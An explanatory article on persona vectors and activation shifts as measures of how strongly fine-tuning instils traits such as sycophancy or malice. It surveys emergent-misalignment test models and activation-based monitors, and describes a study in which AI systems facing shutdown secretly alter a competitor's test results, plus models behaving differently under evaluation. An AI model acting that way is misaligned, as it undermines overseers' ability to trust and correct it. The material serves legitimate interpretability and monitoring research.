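# Activation shift along trait directions as a measure of how strongly fine-tuning instilled a disposition

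## What an activation shift along a trait direction measures

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Some directions in the space of those numbers correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or malice. Further training can move the activations along such a direction, and the activation shift is the distance they move. Researchers use it to estimate how strongly the training instilled the trait, mostly in models they have deliberately made sycophantic, malicious or deceptive for research.

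### Activations, test models and judges

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers that each update it, and the model converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector for a given token at a given layer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

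Researchers who study model internals treat many concepts as directions in this space. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that if you drop a perpendicular from the activation onto the direction, the point where it lands indicates how salient the concept is for the model at that moment. The position of that point along the direction is the projection. If the direction has length one, the projection is the dot product of the activation and the direction. A trait direction is one that separates text or prompts that show a trait from those that do not.

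Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. The rank of these additions sets their capacity. A test model ("model organism" in the literature) is a model that researchers fine-tune to have some disposition so that they can study it. "Disposition" here means a stable tendency to behave in a particular way, as defined in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026).

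Many test models come from research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf notes that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot have been the cause. Turner and colleagues later produced the same kind of misbehaviour with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

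Researchers measure how often a test model misbehaves by sampling its answers to a set of questions and having a second language model, the judge, score each answer against a written rubric. In the usual protocol for emergent misalignment, the judge scores alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The expression rate is the share of answers that the judge marks as showing the trait, and it depends heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf, Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

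### The formula and a worked example

To take the measurement, run one fixed set of prompts through the model before fine-tuning and again after it. Average the activations at one layer each time. The difference between the two averages is the activation drift, and its projection onto the trait direction is the activation shift:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot d, \qquad \|d\| = 1$$

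Here $\bar{h}$ is a mean activation and $d$ is the trait direction. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) projects each mean onto $d$ and then subtracts, while *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) subtracts the means and then projects the difference. Both give the same result because the dot product is linear.

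Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands. Let the trait direction be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let fine-tuning move the mean activation from (1, 2) to (4, 3).

- The drift is (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1).
- The shift is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. (The mean stood at 2.2 along the direction before training and at 4.8 afterwards.)
- The length of the whole drift is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16.
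- The drift cosine, which is the shift divided by the length of the drift, is 2.6 / 3.16 ≈ 0.82.

The drift cosine runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much of the movement was along the trait direction. In the example, most of it was, and 1.8 units were perpendicular to that direction. If the mean had moved from (1, 2) to (5, −1) instead, the drift would have been (4, −3), with a length of 5. This is a bigger change to the model than the first one, but its shift is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. A negative shift means that the model moved away from the trait.

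Cosines in real models are much smaller. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-1 LoRA and measured a shift of 15.1 along a misalignment direction. The whole drift had a length of about 88, which gives a drift cosine of 0.17. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.014, so 0.17 is about twelve times what chance would produce. But the trait direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the drift (0.17 × 0.17), so most of the change in the mean activation was in other directions.

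### From steering to persona vectors

The measure grew out of a technique for controlling a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it generates text. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) recounts that several groups in 2023 and 2024 found that this worked. They built on the hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts linearly. A common way to find such a direction was to take the difference between a model's activations in two opposed conditions.

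In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues extended the approach to character traits and named the resulting directions persona vectors. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team compared a model's activations under prompts to exhibit a trait with its activations under prompts to suppress it. The team mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and covered optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in supplementary analyses. Adding the evil vector during generation induced misaligned behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour.

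Chen and colleagues also reported that shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning correlated with changes in the trait that the fine-tuned models went on to show. Beckmann and Butlin later wrote that the vectors "predict and control" the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) lists predicting such shifts among the method's uses, along with flagging training data likely to cause them. Directions first used to steer models had thus also become a way to measure them. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does both, steering a model in economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and reporting the projection onto the persona vector beside a judge's rating from 0 to 100.

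The activation shift would be an exact measure in a simple case. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a LoRA addition can learn to add one constant vector to every activation. If that vector is α times the trait direction, fine-tuning does exactly what steering with strength α does, so the shift at that layer is α and the drift cosine is 1. Drake and Eberstadt measured a drift cosine of 0.17 in real fine-tuning, which is far from this ideal, so a shift of a given size need not have the same effect as steering by that amount.

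There is causal evidence that movement along persona directions affects behaviour. Nadaf identified a small group of these directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, then removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the experiment covered only one model and removed several directions together. The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data taught, so it blocked more than a general disposition to misbehave. The results also give no rule for converting a distance along one direction into a rate of behaviour.

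### Detecting, ranking and grading

A researcher who measures a shift of 2.6 might want to know whether fine-tuning changed the disposition at all (detecting), whether this test model has more of it than another (ranking), or how much of it the model has (grading). Each question needs stronger evidence than the one before, but people tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to the next.

Detecting a change in a disposition requires knowing what the shift looks like when the disposition has stayed the same. That shift will rarely be zero, because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce slightly different models, and harmless fine-tuning also moves activations. Kaplan compares the problem to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice for the same object. He uses the difference between two fine-tunes with different seeds as the noise floor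 for his internal readings. When he measures behaviour, he mainly compares against a model fine-tuned on correct advice, because comparing against the original model would mix the effect of the harmful content with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Activation shifts can rank models only if the noise floor is low and a larger shift goes with more of the disposition across the models being compared. A measure that jumped at the first trace of a trait and then stayed flat would detect the trait perfectly, but it could not rank models by how strongly they have it. The shifts must also be in a common unit. Typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80 among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned, so a raw shift of 2.6 in two of them would not mean that both had shifted equally.

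To use the shift to grade how strongly fine-tuning instilled a disposition, we need to know what a shift of a given size corresponds to in behaviour, just as a scale has to be checked against known weights. The closest equivalent in Kaplan's study is a series of fine-tunes on 6,000 medical questions and answers, in which he varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. He controlled the amount of harmful training in this series, but the strength of the resulting disposition still has to be measured, so relating shifts to behaviour also requires data on how often each model expresses the trait.

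Nghiem and colleagues found that a monitor based on activation shifts still ranked checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) well after a change of training method, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same rate of misaligned answers. They fitted the monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, to predict a model's rate of misaligned answers from its shifts along seven trait directions. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On new LoRA runs, the best version of the monitor missed about 2% of dangerous checkpoints. The team then applied monitors fitted in this way to full fine-tuning without adjustment. These monitors ranked the checkpoints with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 (the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance), but at the old threshold they missed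 more than 21% of the dangerous checkpoints.

An activation shift measures how much a trait changed during fine-tuning, not how strong it is afterwards. A model that flattered its users half the time before fine-tuning, and still does, has a shift near zero but is still sycophantic. Behavioural measures of change have the same limitation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides the change in a rate by the most it could have risen, so a model going from 10% to 55% and a model going from 60% to 80% both score 0.5. That is a sensible way to compare the effects of two datasets, but working out how often the model now misbehaves also requires the starting rate.

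### Why a graded reading is wanted

A yes-or-no check for misalignment gives the same result for every test model it identifies as misaligned, however strong the misalignment. Researchers need to distinguish strongly misaligned models from weakly misaligned ones to test whether a detection method works better on the strongly misaligned ones.

Expression rates can do this, but they require generating and judging many answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 prompts and eight answers to each, or 1,344 answers per model. The rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The financial model probably does misbehave more than the other two, but the medical and sports models differ by only seven answers out of 1,344, which is too few to rank them. Kaplan calculates that halving the smallest change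 a test can reliably detect takes four times as many questions. Comparisons are even harder at low rates. He asks whether a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would be real, and in a test of 1,344 answers that would be a rise from about five misaligned answers to about twelve.

Judging also loses information. Labelling answers only as aligned or misaligned misses those that are still acceptable but more self-serving than before, which is why Kaplan also had a judge rate answers from 1 to 7. A scale with more points does not always give finer ratings. Nadaf found that a judge scoring alignment from 0 to 100 used only about ten distinct values, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

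The activation shift varies continuously and takes little compute to measure. Every ten training steps, Nghiem and colleagues run 115 prompts through the checkpoint and record the activations, without generating any text or calling a judge. Drake and Eberstadt, by comparison, sampled between 800 and 2,000 answers for each model in their main behavioural tests. Measuring the shift requires access to the model's internals, which people who use a model through a company's interface lack. And before the shift can be used in place of an expression rate, someone still has to fine-tune a set of models, sample their answers and pay for the judge.

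## Building a trait direction and checking that it works

To calculate an activation shift, researchers have to build a trait direction for each model and each trait. Subtracting the average activations in one condition from those in an opposed condition produces a vector even if the model doesn't represent the trait, so researchers also have to check that the vector is related to the trait.

### Extraction step by step

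Most recent studies use the procedure of Chen and colleagues or a variation on it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied it to OLMo-3-7B, an open language model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For one trait, the steps are:

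1. Write two opposed instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. In a chat model they go into the system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation that sets how the model should behave.
2. Ask the same questions under both instructions and sample the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction. One of the prompts is about finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
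3. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Keep only the answers that make sense and do what the instruction asked.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, and then average over all the answers to the same instruction.
5. Subtract the mean for the suppressed trait from the mean for the expressed trait.
6. Divide the result by its own length.

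As a formula, with $\bar{h}^{+}$ for the mean activation when the model shows the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ for the mean when it does not:

$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\|\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}\|}$$

If the two means were (5, 6) and (2, 2), the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction used in the earlier worked example.

Asking the same questions under both instructions prevents differences in topic from affecting the direction. If the evil answers were about money and the harmless ones about cooking, the direction would partly separate money from cooking. The filter removes answers in which the model ignored its instruction. A model told to be evil may refuse, and refusals would pull the "evil" mean towards ordinary behaviour. But the filter also makes the direction depend on how the judge interprets the trait. If the rubric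 overlooks a form of sycophancy, the filter excludes answers that show only that form from the average.

A researcher can also train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as the direction instead of the difference of means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two methods can disagree. If the groups otherwise match, the difference of means estimates the direction along which activations change with the concept. A probe can learn a different direction because that direction detects the concept more accurately.

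For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The trait raises only the first, while answer length raises or lowers both by the same amount. If answer length is balanced between the groups, the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is about (0.71, −0.71). If fine-tuning lowered only the second number, the trait would appear to rise along the probe's direction and stay unchanged along the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore safer for measuring a shift.

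### What each choice lets into the direction

Nghiem and colleagues build trait directions without generating or judging any answers. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, paired each prompt with 30 questions, and recorded the activation at the last input token, just before the model would start to answer. This gives 150 activations for each set of prompts. However, the inputs in one set contain instructions such as "You have no safety constraints", and the direction may partly encode the presence of those instructions. The method also doesn't test whether the model would have followed them.

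Averaging activations over the response tokens bases the direction on behaviour the model produced, but the direction then also partly reflects the vocabulary, tone and length of the responses. For example, evil answers probably mention harm more often, and sycophantic ones probably contain more praise.

The same problem affects readings taken from responses. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a direction for self-preservation and gave three open models scenarios in which an AI system facing shutdown could save itself by doing harm, for instance by secretly changing a competitor's test results. When a model chose the harmful option, the average activation over its response lay further along the direction. This is consistent with the direction tracking self-preservation, but a response that announces sabotage in order to survive might also score higher just because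 of its topic.

Nadaf controls for wording by having the model process the same answer after two different system prompts. The model first writes the answer under a neutral system prompt. It then processes the answer once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker. Fel and colleagues used a similar control in an image classifier, placing 64 birds on both a land and a water background so that subtracting the means isolated the background.

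Even when the text is identical, describing a speaker as reckless may also suggest a certain style. Nadaf checked for this by building comparison directions from prompts that differed only in style or only in topic. He then extracted several persona directions for each of four subject areas and measured how much the part shared by all four areas overlapped with the comparison directions. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random directions score about 0.002, the overlap was 0.18 with style and 0.10 with topic, so the persona directions are mostly distinct from style but not free of it. Because the model reads neutral text, the method may also miss internal activity that occurs only when the model itself is writing something reckless.

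A direction can also come from two checkpoints instead of two prompts. This direction is the activation drift of a harmful fine-tune, scaled to length one. The same fine-tuned model would have a drift cosine of exactly 1 with it, whatever the training had done. For a different model, the direction measures how much that model's drift resembles the original drift, including any changes unrelated to the trait.

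Those other changes can be large. In two of their four main models, Nghiem and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless maths problems and on bad medical advice moved the seven trait projections along nearly the same main axis (the cosine was about 0.98 in both models). A direction built from one harmful fine-tune could therefore also register harmless training. Subtracting a model fine-tuned on matched harmless data, instead of the original model, would remove much of the shift that harmful and harmless training share. Nghiem's team took all their directions from prompts in the starting model, and a monitor using these directions outperformed one using the seven main axes of the drift itself.

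### Choosing the layer

A common way to choose a layer is to extract a direction at several layers, steer the model with each, and see where steering has the most effect. But steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, which also counts as a large effect. Nghiem and colleagues therefore considered only layers at which the steered text stayed coherent. Among these they chose one where steering changed the text strongly, and when two layers had similar effects, they preferred the one with more coherent text. They needed a single layer for seven traits, so they repeated the search for each trait and confirmed that steering at the shared layer came close to the maximum effect every time.

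The best layer differs between models. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They tested five layers at six steering strengths, including zero. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The full search took about 13 GPU-hours per trait, so reusing a layer from earlier work is appealing. Lu and colleagues used layer 20 in all three of their models because Chen and colleagues had found that persona vectors work best around there. Lu's team also compared results at neighbouring layers. Zeng's findings support layer 20 for Qwen3-8B, one of Lu's three models, but are not evidence that it suits the other two.

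### Testing the direction

The simplest test is whether the direction separates examples that weren't used to build it. The researcher projects activations from new questions onto the direction and calculates the AUROC. Passing this test shows that the direction correlates with the trait, but something else could explain the correlation.

Steering is a more direct test, because it shows whether moving along the direction changes what the model does. It needs a control, since adding any large enough vector might disrupt the model's normal behaviour. When Nadaf replaced his persona vectors with random ones of the same length, misalignment no longer rose with steering strength. Lu and colleagues found that adding the self-preservation vector made models choose the harmful option more often, and subtracting it made them choose it less often. If the vector only disrupted the models, reversing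 its sign would be unlikely to reverse the effect. Zeng and colleagues ran no random-vector controls, so any vector of the same size might have produced some of their steering gains.

The direction should also stay much the same when the researcher changes details that shouldn't matter. Nghiem and colleagues reworded their extraction prompts and dropped some of them, and the main axis of drift, calculated from all seven traits, kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the original. This suggests that the combined axis is stable, but a single trait's direction could vary more.

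Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the prompts more drastically. They extracted an evil vector from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from stories, and tested each vector on all three kinds of text. Eight of the nine combinations raised the evil score significantly. The size of the increase depended more on the kind of text a vector was tested on than on the kind it came from. The three vectors added 19 to 26 points in dialogue but only 4 to 7 in stories.

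If the procedure samples answers, changing the random seed changes the answers and therefore slightly changes the direction. A researcher can repeat the extraction with several seeds and compare the resulting directions by cosine similarity. Activations at the last prompt token do not depend on the seed because they involve no sampling, but numerical precision can still affect them. In one small model, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the originals to 0.976 at the worst layer. Extracting the direction and measuring the shift at the same precision is therefore safest.

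### A direction that failed on new questions

The 16-bit comparison comes from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Adil, 2026), which shows that a useless direction can look convincing. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then pushed back on the answers, for example by expressing doubt or claiming expertise. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. To find a direction for giving in, the researchers took the activation at the last token before the second answer and compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it stood firm on the same question. Unlike most extraction studies, this one compared behavior that the model had not been instructed to produce.

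In a pilot with Qwen, the difference of means separated 52 cases drawn from 13 questions with an AUROC of 0.81, but the researchers had built the direction from those same cases. With 1,536 dimensions in each activation and only 52 cases, a difference of means can separate almost any two groups, because each case pulls its own group's mean towards itself. One warning sign was that the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer.

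To control for this, they left out one question at a time, built the direction from the others and scored the left-out cases. They left out whole questions because cases about the same question share most of their text, so leaving out a single case would keep near-copies of it in the training set. The pilot's AUROC fell to 0.53, about chance. As the sample grew from 52 to 355 cases, even the AUROC on the cases used to build the direction fell from 0.79 to 0.62.

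They also repeated the procedure 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question, to measure the AUROC that meaningless labels produce. They had decided in advance that a usable direction must reach an AUROC of 0.70 on the left-out questions and exceed the shuffled average by more than two standard deviations. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to look for a direction that separates prompts with pushback from prompts without it.

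| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the cases used to build the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| AUROC on left-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled average plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| AUROC of the control direction on left-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. Qwen's result was slightly above the shuffled-label threshold, but it came from the best of 28 layers and was far below 0.70. The control shows that the procedure can find a direction, although this one was easy to find, since it appeared in the first layers and prompts with pushback are longer and formatted differently. A perfect score on the control does not show that the procedure would find a faint direction, but Aamir and Adil point out that an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably cleared the shuffled-label thresholds.

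The result covers only one way of reading activations at one position in two very small models, so these models may still represent sycophancy internally. Aamir and Adil also cite work by Genadi and colleagues, who could separate sycophantic from other activations with a probe but found that steering worked only through a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). Reading a trait at some point in a model therefore does not guarantee that it can be steered there. Overfitting is a problem for many traits besides capitulation, since extraction sets often contain only a few hundred examples of activations with thousands of numbers each. Good separation of those same examples is therefore no evidence that a direction works.

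### From separating extremes to grading

A direction that passes on new questions may still fail to measure how strongly an answer shows the trait. A difference of means uses only the two ends of the scale, so mild cases don't influence it and may not fall evenly between the ends. Suppose the mean activation is (0, 0) for answers with no sycophancy and (4, 0) for extremely sycophantic ones. The unit direction is then (1, 0), which separates the two ends wherever mild sycophancy lies. Mild sycophancy at (3.8, 0.5) would project to 3.8, almost the same as extreme sycophancy, while at (0.3, 3) it would project to 0.3, almost the same as none.

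Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to solve this by including responses from the middle of the scale. They had a model write a neutral response to each prompt and then rewrite it three times, making it more sycophantic each time. They did the same in the opposite direction, towards rejecting the user's view, which gave seven levels from −3 to +3. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large learned set. The set had 65,536 features, of which about 91 were active for a typical input.

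They kept a feature for sycophancy only if its mean activation $\bar{a}$ never fell from one level to the next:

$$\bar{a}^{(0)} \le \bar{a}^{(+1)} \le \bar{a}^{(+2)} \le \bar{a}^{(+3)}$$

The same rule in reverse selected features for rejection. Adding up the selected features gives a graded score for a response. The rule is fairly loose, because if an irrelevant feature's four averages varied at random, they would be in rising order one time in 24. With thousands of candidates, many irrelevant features could pass by luck. As a check, Bohacek and colleagues compared the selected features with the same number of random ones. The selected features' activity correlated at 0.26 to 0.75 with five of seven signs of sycophancy, such as flattery, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for the random features.

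A classifier using the selected graded features sorted responses into rejecting, neutral and sycophantic with 98.3% accuracy. One using features from an ordinary two-way contrast did equally well on the original kind of prompt, but its accuracy fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% on three new sets of scenarios, where the graded features stayed at 98.3% or above. Steering with the graded features was also more effective, lowering the sycophancy score to 0.33 with the best of ten settings, compared with 0.43 for persona vectors. That comparison used 50 scenarios and the scores varied widely between them, so the difference is only about twice its standard error.

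The seven levels are in the right order but not evenly spaced. When a judge rated the responses from −10 to +10, the average rose by almost 12 points between levels −1 and 0 (from −5.8 to 6.0), but by less than 4 points between levels 0 and +2. Nearly all responses at the top two levels received the same rating. A score that rises with every level can therefore rank responses without measuring how much more sycophantic one is than another. Bohacek and colleagues also graded individual responses from a single model rather than comparing fine-tuned models.

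### Traits without a direction and borrowed directions

The standard procedure fails for some traits. Zeng and colleagues called a trait steerable if the model showed little of it at first and steering raised the judge's score by at least 10 points out of 100. They called it natural if the score was already 70 or more and steering added at most 10 points. They called it intractable if the score started below 70 and steering barely changed it, or if there were no usable examples to extract a direction from. Of the 53 traits in Qwen3-8B, 28 were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, and the team could not build a direction for the remaining trait, evil.

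The natural traits included all nine that concern working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. The score for a natural trait has hardly any room to rise, so a small steering effect is only weak evidence that the direction is wrong. Subtracting the direction would be a better test.

The original gpt-oss-20b refused to produce evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there were none to contrast with its other answers. Zeng and colleagues instead used a publicly available fine-tuned version of the model that puts completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 56 out of 100 for evil under the positive prompts and 4 under the negative ones, which was enough to build a direction. Adding this direction to the original model raised its average evil score as high as 62, at layer 14, although the model still refused some requests after starting to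 reason about them. However, gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers, and without a random-vector control it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to evil.

Directions can also come from an earlier stage of the same model's training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not extract any from the earliest copies of OLMo-3-7B, which wrote incoherent text or failed to express the traits. Extraction began to work after only 0.22% of pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text), and the directions from that point could still steer the finished chat model. In Apertus-8B, another open model, however, directions for the trait "evil" from much of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

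A borrowed direction that steers a model successfully may still be too inaccurate to measure a shift. The earliest usable vectors in OLMo had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. If fine-tuning moved the activations exactly along the later vector, projecting the shift onto the early one would capture only about 30% of the movement. The projection could also be large when the activations had moved at right angles to the later vector.

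Every measurement of a shift applies a direction from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, but the trait's direction may have changed in between. Fel and colleagues followed the background direction in their image classifier during training and found that it barely moved under ordinary training. When they penalised the model for relying on that direction, the classifier began to represent the background along a different one, and they had to recalculate the direction every 100 steps. A direction from the starting model is therefore least reliable when fine-tuning discourages the model from using it. Extracting the direction again from the fine-tuned model shows how far it has moved.

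## Measuring the shift and choosing its unit

The size of an activation shift depends on which text the models process and on the unit of measurement. Two models can rank in opposite orders under two reasonable units.

### The procedure

Researchers average the original and fine-tuned models' activations separately over a set of prompts, subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and project the difference onto the trait direction. The trait direction, layer, prompts and token position must be the same for both models.

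Nghiem and colleagues use 115 prompts, none of which mentions the traits. Of these, 100 are split equally among technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, and the other 15 pressure the model, for instance by telling it to just say yes. The team reads the activation at the last input token, the same position it used to build the directions.

Extracting the direction again between two measurements can change the measured shift even if the model hasn't changed. When Nghiem's team had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 extraction prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.65. If a drift lay exactly along an original direction, the new direction with the lowest cosine would register only 65% of it.

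The size of the shift also depends on the layer. Drake and Eberstadt found that movement towards misalignment was concentrated in the late layers of their models, so the same measurement at an early layer would have been much smaller. Switching to another set of prompts changed the drift cosine modestly, from 0.11 to 0.14 for their rank-32 LoRA model and from −0.10 to −0.08 for their fully fine-tuned model. Differences of a few hundredths between studies that use different prompts therefore mean little. The prompt format should also stay fixed, because one of their models gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain format used for training but only 2.1% of the time in the usual chat format.

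Averaging over prompts can hide which prompts the shift came from. If fine-tuning moves the activation by 20 units on one prompt in ten and doesn't change the others, the mean shift is 2, the same as if it had moved the activation by 2 on every prompt. Projecting each prompt's activation separately distinguishes the two cases with almost no extra computation.

### The model's own answers or fixed text

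Many trait directions come from activations averaged over answers, so it seems natural to measure the shift on answers too. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, which studied how telling a model to adopt a persona changes the empathy it expresses. Each model replied to someone seeking support. The researchers then ran the prompt and reply through the model again and averaged the activations over the reply's tokens.

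A shift measured this way partly restates what the model wrote. Suppose fine-tuning changes only how often a model gives misaligned answers, from a share $p_{\text{before}}$ to $p_{\text{after}}$, and has no effect on how it processes any given text. Let $\bar{m}^{+}$ be the mean activation over misaligned answers and $\bar{m}^{-}$ the mean over all others. Then

$$\text{shift} = (p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})\,(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}) \cdot d$$

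If the two kinds of answer lie 10 units apart along the direction, a rise in the expression rate from 5% to 35% produces a shift of 3 units. The shift is then proportional to the change in the rate, even though the activations contain no information beyond what is in the answers. A strong correlation between such shifts and behaviour could therefore mean only that the direction separates two kinds of text.

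Running the fine-tuned model's answers through the starting model separates the two sources of the shift. Write $\bar{h}_{\text{before}}(T)$ for the starting model's mean activation on a set of answers $T$, and $\bar{h}_{\text{after}}(T)$ for the fine-tuned model's. The drift is then the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar{h}_{\text{after}}(T_{\text{after}}) - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}(T_{\text{after}})}_{\text{same text, different models}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{h}_{\text{before}}(T_{\text{after}}) - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}(T_{\text{before}})}_{\text{same model, different text}}$$

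Only the first part reflects a change in how the model processes text, because the second would appear even if someone else had written the new answers.

A model's own answers can also differ in ways unrelated to the trait. After training on code, Drake and Eberstadt's models often answered ordinary questions with code, and the share of prose answers fell from about 80% to 12% as the LoRA rank increased. Averaging activations over those answers would have partly measured the difference between code and prose. Measuring the drift on a fixed set of prompts avoided this.

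Fixed text can be the prompt alone, with the activation read at its last token, or a prompt followed by an answer prepared in advance. Another reason Nghiem and colleagues avoided generated answers is that models can behave differently when they are being evaluated.

However, fixed text may miss a disposition that appears only while the model is writing. A model might begin with sound medical advice and recommend a dangerous dose in the third sentence, and the activation just before its first word might look normal. Having the model read a prepared answer may not help, since the model didn't write it. Nghiem's monitor missed only about 2% of dangerous checkpoints, so much of the change that accompanies emergent misalignment seems to be present before these models start to answer. The same may not be true of a disposition such as deception, which can depend on how a conversation develops.

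### Raw shifts and drift cosines

The raw shift is in the units of the model's own activations. That is fine for comparing checkpoints of one model at one layer, but it can mislead when one kind of training changes the model much more than another. Besides the rank-1 LoRA model with a shift of 15.1, Drake and Eberstadt trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with full fine-tuning, which moved it the opposite way along the misalignment direction:

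| | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | +15.1 | −16.1 |
| Length of the whole drift | 88 | 154 |
| Drift cosine | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Share of the squared drift | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The raw shifts are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, but full fine-tuning moved the activations 1.75 times as far overall, so a smaller share of its movement was along the trait direction. Drake and Eberstadt therefore treat the change of sign as the robust result and do not claim that the two shifts are equally strong.

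The last row follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length of the drift is the squared shift plus the squared length of the part perpendicular to the trait direction, so the shift's share of the squared length is the square of the cosine. In the LoRA model, the perpendicular part has a length of 86.7, only slightly less than the length of the whole drift.

A small share of the activation shift doesn't imply a small effect on behaviour. Ha and colleagues found that three empathy directions together captured only about 3% of the squared activation shift caused by their persona prompts, though the prompts changed the empathy scores substantially. That result comes from prompting rather than fine-tuning, and the rest of the shift may include other activity that affects empathy.

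The drift cosine ignores how far the model moved, so a model that has hardly changed can have a high cosine. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on sequences of numbers with negative associations, the drift was only 1.6% as long as the starting activation, and the model stayed well-behaved. The drift's cosine with the main axis of harmful drift was still 0.88.

The cosine also falls when fine-tuning changes something unrelated to the trait. In the earlier example with two numbers, the shift was 2.6, the perpendicular movement was 1.8 and the cosine was 0.82. Adding 6 units of perpendicular movement, perhaps because the model also learned a new answer format, would leave the shift at 2.6 but lower the cosine to 0.32.

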